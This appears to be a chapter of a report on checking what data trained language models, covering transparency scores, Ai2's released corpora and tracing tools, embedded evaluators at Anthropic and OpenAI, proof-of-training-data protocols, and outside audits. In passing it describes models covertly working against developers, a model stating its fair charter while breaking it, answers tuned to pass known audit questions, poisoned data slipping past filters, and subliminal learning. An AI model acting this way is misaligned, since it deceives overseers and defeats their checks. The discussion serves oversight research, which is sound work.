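IBM accounts for much of the second average. Without it, the other 12 companies average about 8 percent on data properties.

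Three more indicators deal directly with filtering, and together they require a company to disclose its processing methods, the purpose of each one and how it carries them out. Anthropic evidently scored on none of them, because it got at most 3 of the 34 points for everything that goes into building a model, and its score for data acquisition already accounts for three.

The average total score fell from 58 to 41 in a year, but this overstates the decline because the team replaced more than half the indicators and made others stricter. The fall in cooperation is easier to interpret. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

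Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, but note that such pressures can't explain the large differences between companies. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which may insist on knowing more. The scores predate most of the European summaries, so some companies would probably do slightly better on data sources today. Like a datasheet, the index relies on companies' own descriptions, and a false description could earn the same point as a true one.

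### Publishing the whole corpus

Readers who can download the training data don't have to rely on a description of it, but few developers release it. Most "open" models are only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the usual definition of open-source software.

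Ai2 has gone much further, and it started before Olmo 3. With its first model, *OLMo* (2024), it released the full pretraining corpus, more than 500 checkpoints per model and tools that show which text the model was trained on at each step. The corpus, *Dolma* (2024), came with a completed datasheet and is free to download, so readers can check the datasheet against the data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the next generation, for which Ai2 again released the full training data and code, along with thousands of checkpoints.

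Outsiders can check Olmo 3 for filtering that a statutory summary would not reveal. If Ai2 had removed every right-leaning document between its published pool and its final mix, a researcher could run a political classifier on both and see that those documents were missing from the mix. Filters applied before the pool was published are harder to check, but the code and Common Crawl are both public, so the researcher could run the same steps on a sample of raw pages. The main gap in these checks is text that Ai2's own crawler never fetched.

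Checkpoints help show when a model changed. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 23.5 on maths tests after pretraining, 59.8 after midtraining and 54.4 after the stage that taught it to handle long inputs. Anyone can download the three versions and repeat the test, or ask them about immigration. If the answers change between two checkpoints, the training text used between them is the obvious place to look for the cause.

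A researcher can also start from a single answer and search for its possible sources. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this, built mostly at Ai2. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them. To do this quickly, it uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The tool looks up a phrase by checking the middle of this list, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating with the half that remains. With 6 trillion positions, this takes about 43 steps.

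A match shows that the phrase was in the training text, but the model may have learned it elsewhere or composed it from common words. The tool can also miss a source if the wording differs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below another method, on a 100-point scale for how high the true source ranked in the results. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short pieces that many documents share. Paraphrased prose should cause similar trouble. If a model learned an opinion from thousands of pages and expresses it in its own words, there may be no single source document.

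### What full release costs

Publishing a corpus means distributing copies of other people's text, which may create legal problems beyond those of training on it. It also gives every copyright holder a searchable record of what the developer used.

Hazardous text is harder to disclose, because the documents needed to find a filter's mistakes may be too dangerous to publish. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the biology documents that their filter had removed. If a developer releases only the text it kept, outsiders may still be unable to judge what it removed. Publishing the filters also helps attackers plant text, since they could test a poisoned page against the code until it passes.

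Releasing a corpus also gives up a competitive advantage. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million. By IBM's account, $4 million of that went on data processing, twice as much as on the final pretraining run. A rival that could download the finished corpus would save most of that $4 million. Ai2 has less to lose because it wants other people to use its work. Its releases show that full disclosure is possible and useful for research, but they are weak evidence that a commercial developer could afford to do the same.

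### Inspectors inside the companies

Inspection under confidentiality avoids most of these drawbacks. An inspector could look at the removed documents, count how many leaned left and how many leaned right, and publish only the totals. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators into their companies, though for a different purpose.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It is unclear whether the access covers pretraining data. An employee's access might, although many employees of a large company can't open every dataset.

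OpenAI's arrangement covers some training data. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists "training and evaluation data" among the resources assessors may get, depending on what each assessment needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for the four organisations involved.

| Assessor | Subject | Training material it gets |
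|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Relevant training data, selected checkpoints and records of changes to training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and transcripts from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
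| Goodfire | Training runs, examined through the models' internal states | Not specified |

Most of this material comes from post-training. "Relevant training data" could include pretraining text if Apollo Research needs it, but none of the four assessments is about how OpenAI selects text or whether its models favour a political side.

The terms also limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December, for which Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month visit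 by a team of six, with a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

Those rights matter because the company has a reason not to refuse an inspector who can report the refusal. Altman had promised access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

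An assessment of curation could use the same arrangements. A company might let an inspector run a political classifier on its data pool and on its final training set, and agree in advance to publish the two ratios. The public would have to trust the inspector, who would have to trust that the files on the company's computers were the ones used to train the model.

### Proving which data trained a model

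Computation can replace some of that trust. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of parameters. The simplest version builds on an earlier method called proof of learning. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, explains that earlier method in some detail.

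1. Before training, the developer commits to its data and to a random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the text. It can do this by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the files.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints. With each one it records which documents the model has just trained on and the other settings needed to resume from that point.
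3. The verifier picks some segments of the run, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the training on the recorded documents.
4. The verifier compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. If W is the developer's set of parameters and W′ the verifier's, the segment passes when

$$\lVert W'_{i+1} - W_{i+1} \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The tolerance ε is necessary because processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. A verifier who knows the seed can check that the first checkpoint is the untrained model, which guards against a developer training on secret text before starting the official record.

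Repeating every segment would cost as much as the original training. For the larger Olmo 3, that means up to 1.2 million processor-hours, or around $6 million at the $5 an hour implied by Maiwald and colleagues' estimate. Checking a random sample is cheaper. If a share q of the segments are false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

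Suppose a developer divides its training run into 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 30 of them, using 3 percent of the training compute. If the developer lied about 100 segments, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of finding out. If it lied about only one, the chance is 3 percent, and one segment could easily hold the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment. Even 3 percent is a lot of compute for the largest models. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, the frontier figure that Mohri and colleagues used, repeating 3 percent would take about 15 times the compute that trained the larger Olmo 3.

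Choi and colleagues propose a check that takes less computation because the verifier does not have to repeat any training. A model temporarily overfits to text it has just trained on, so it predicts that text better than similar text from elsewhere. The verifier can test whether a checkpoint shows this advantage on the documents it was supposedly just trained on. In the paper's experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every attack then known against proof of learning. Because this check needs the text of the document in question, it is better at exposing documents that the developer falsely claims to have used than at finding ones it used but did not disclose.

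Neither check shows what the developer left out. A developer that deletes every right-leaning document before making its commitment can truthfully prove that it trained on the remaining text and pass every test. To cover omissions, it would also have to commit to the unfiltered pool and the filtering program. The verifier could then run the program on a random sample of the pool and confirm that it keeps the same documents. This should take far less computation than repeating the training, because filters have to be fast enough to run on the whole pool. The proof still wouldn't cover the crawler's choices, though a verifier could compare the pool with Common Crawl.

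Companies have so far shown little interest. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers could in theory make verifiable statements about their data, but that their model cards tended to contain general claims nobody could check. Most summaries published since then contain similar claims. Proof of learning also requires handing over checkpoints, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the verifier would probably have to work inside the company, as the assessors do now.

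### Testing a model from outside

Outsiders without a developer's cooperation can still test the model's answers, for example by checking whether it can complete distinctive passages, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media. A correct completion of a long, unusual phrase is good evidence that the phrase was in the training data. A failure is much weaker evidence that it was absent, because models can't recite most of the text they learn from. A developer can also train a model not to repeat copyrighted passages, which hides the evidence without removing what the model learned from them.

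Memorisation tests are therefore poor at detecting omissions. For an open-weight model, researchers could instead measure how well it predicts different kinds of text. Models trained without medical text predict medical papers badly, and a model trained without one side's political writing might predict that side's articles worse than the other's. The political gap would probably be much smaller than the medical one, because opposing articles on a subject such as immigration share most of their vocabulary. The test also needs the model's probabilities, which ordinary chatbots don't show.

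Asking a model about its positions is more direct and works whatever the cause of a slant, which makes it the most useful method for accidental slants. However, smaller slants take many more questions to detect. Detecting a model that sides with one party on 60 percent of disputed questions takes nearly 200 independent questions, as calculated earlier, but at 55 percent it takes nearly 800. Auditors also have to choose questions that a fair model would split evenly, and that choice is a political judgement.

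A developer that knows the questions can train its model to give balanced answers to them without changing its other answers. A model's stated positions can also mislead when nobody intends it. The model in the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues described its fair charter accurately while breaking it. Auditors should therefore also give a model realistic tasks, such as summarising a news story or drafting a letter to a politician, and keep some tests private.

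### When the text doesn't reveal its effect

Experiments on subliminal learning show that an inspector with the full dataset would still need to question the model. Cloud and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model on the resulting numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but the second model sometimes picked up the obsession, naming cats as its favourite animal and giving answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

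Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Another team found it in one of Google's Gemma models. An inspector who read all the training data would find only numbers, and a political classifier would label all of it neutral.

It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may not occur in pretraining, which adjusts all of a model's parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation on the GPT models. But many developers now train on text generated by other models, so even a weak effect would matter.

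In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers also looked harmless, and they changed a model's language only when mixed with clean lists.

The more reliable check is to train models with and without a suspect portion of the data, keep everything else the same, and compare their answers. Waight and colleagues did something similar when they added different kinds of Chinese news to Llama 2. An inspector could begin with small models, though a large model might respond differently. Clarke and colleagues' result means that the rest of the training mixture has to be present. The work requires the data and a lot of computing power. Apollo Research will have some of each at OpenAI, but will use them to look for models that work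 against their developers.
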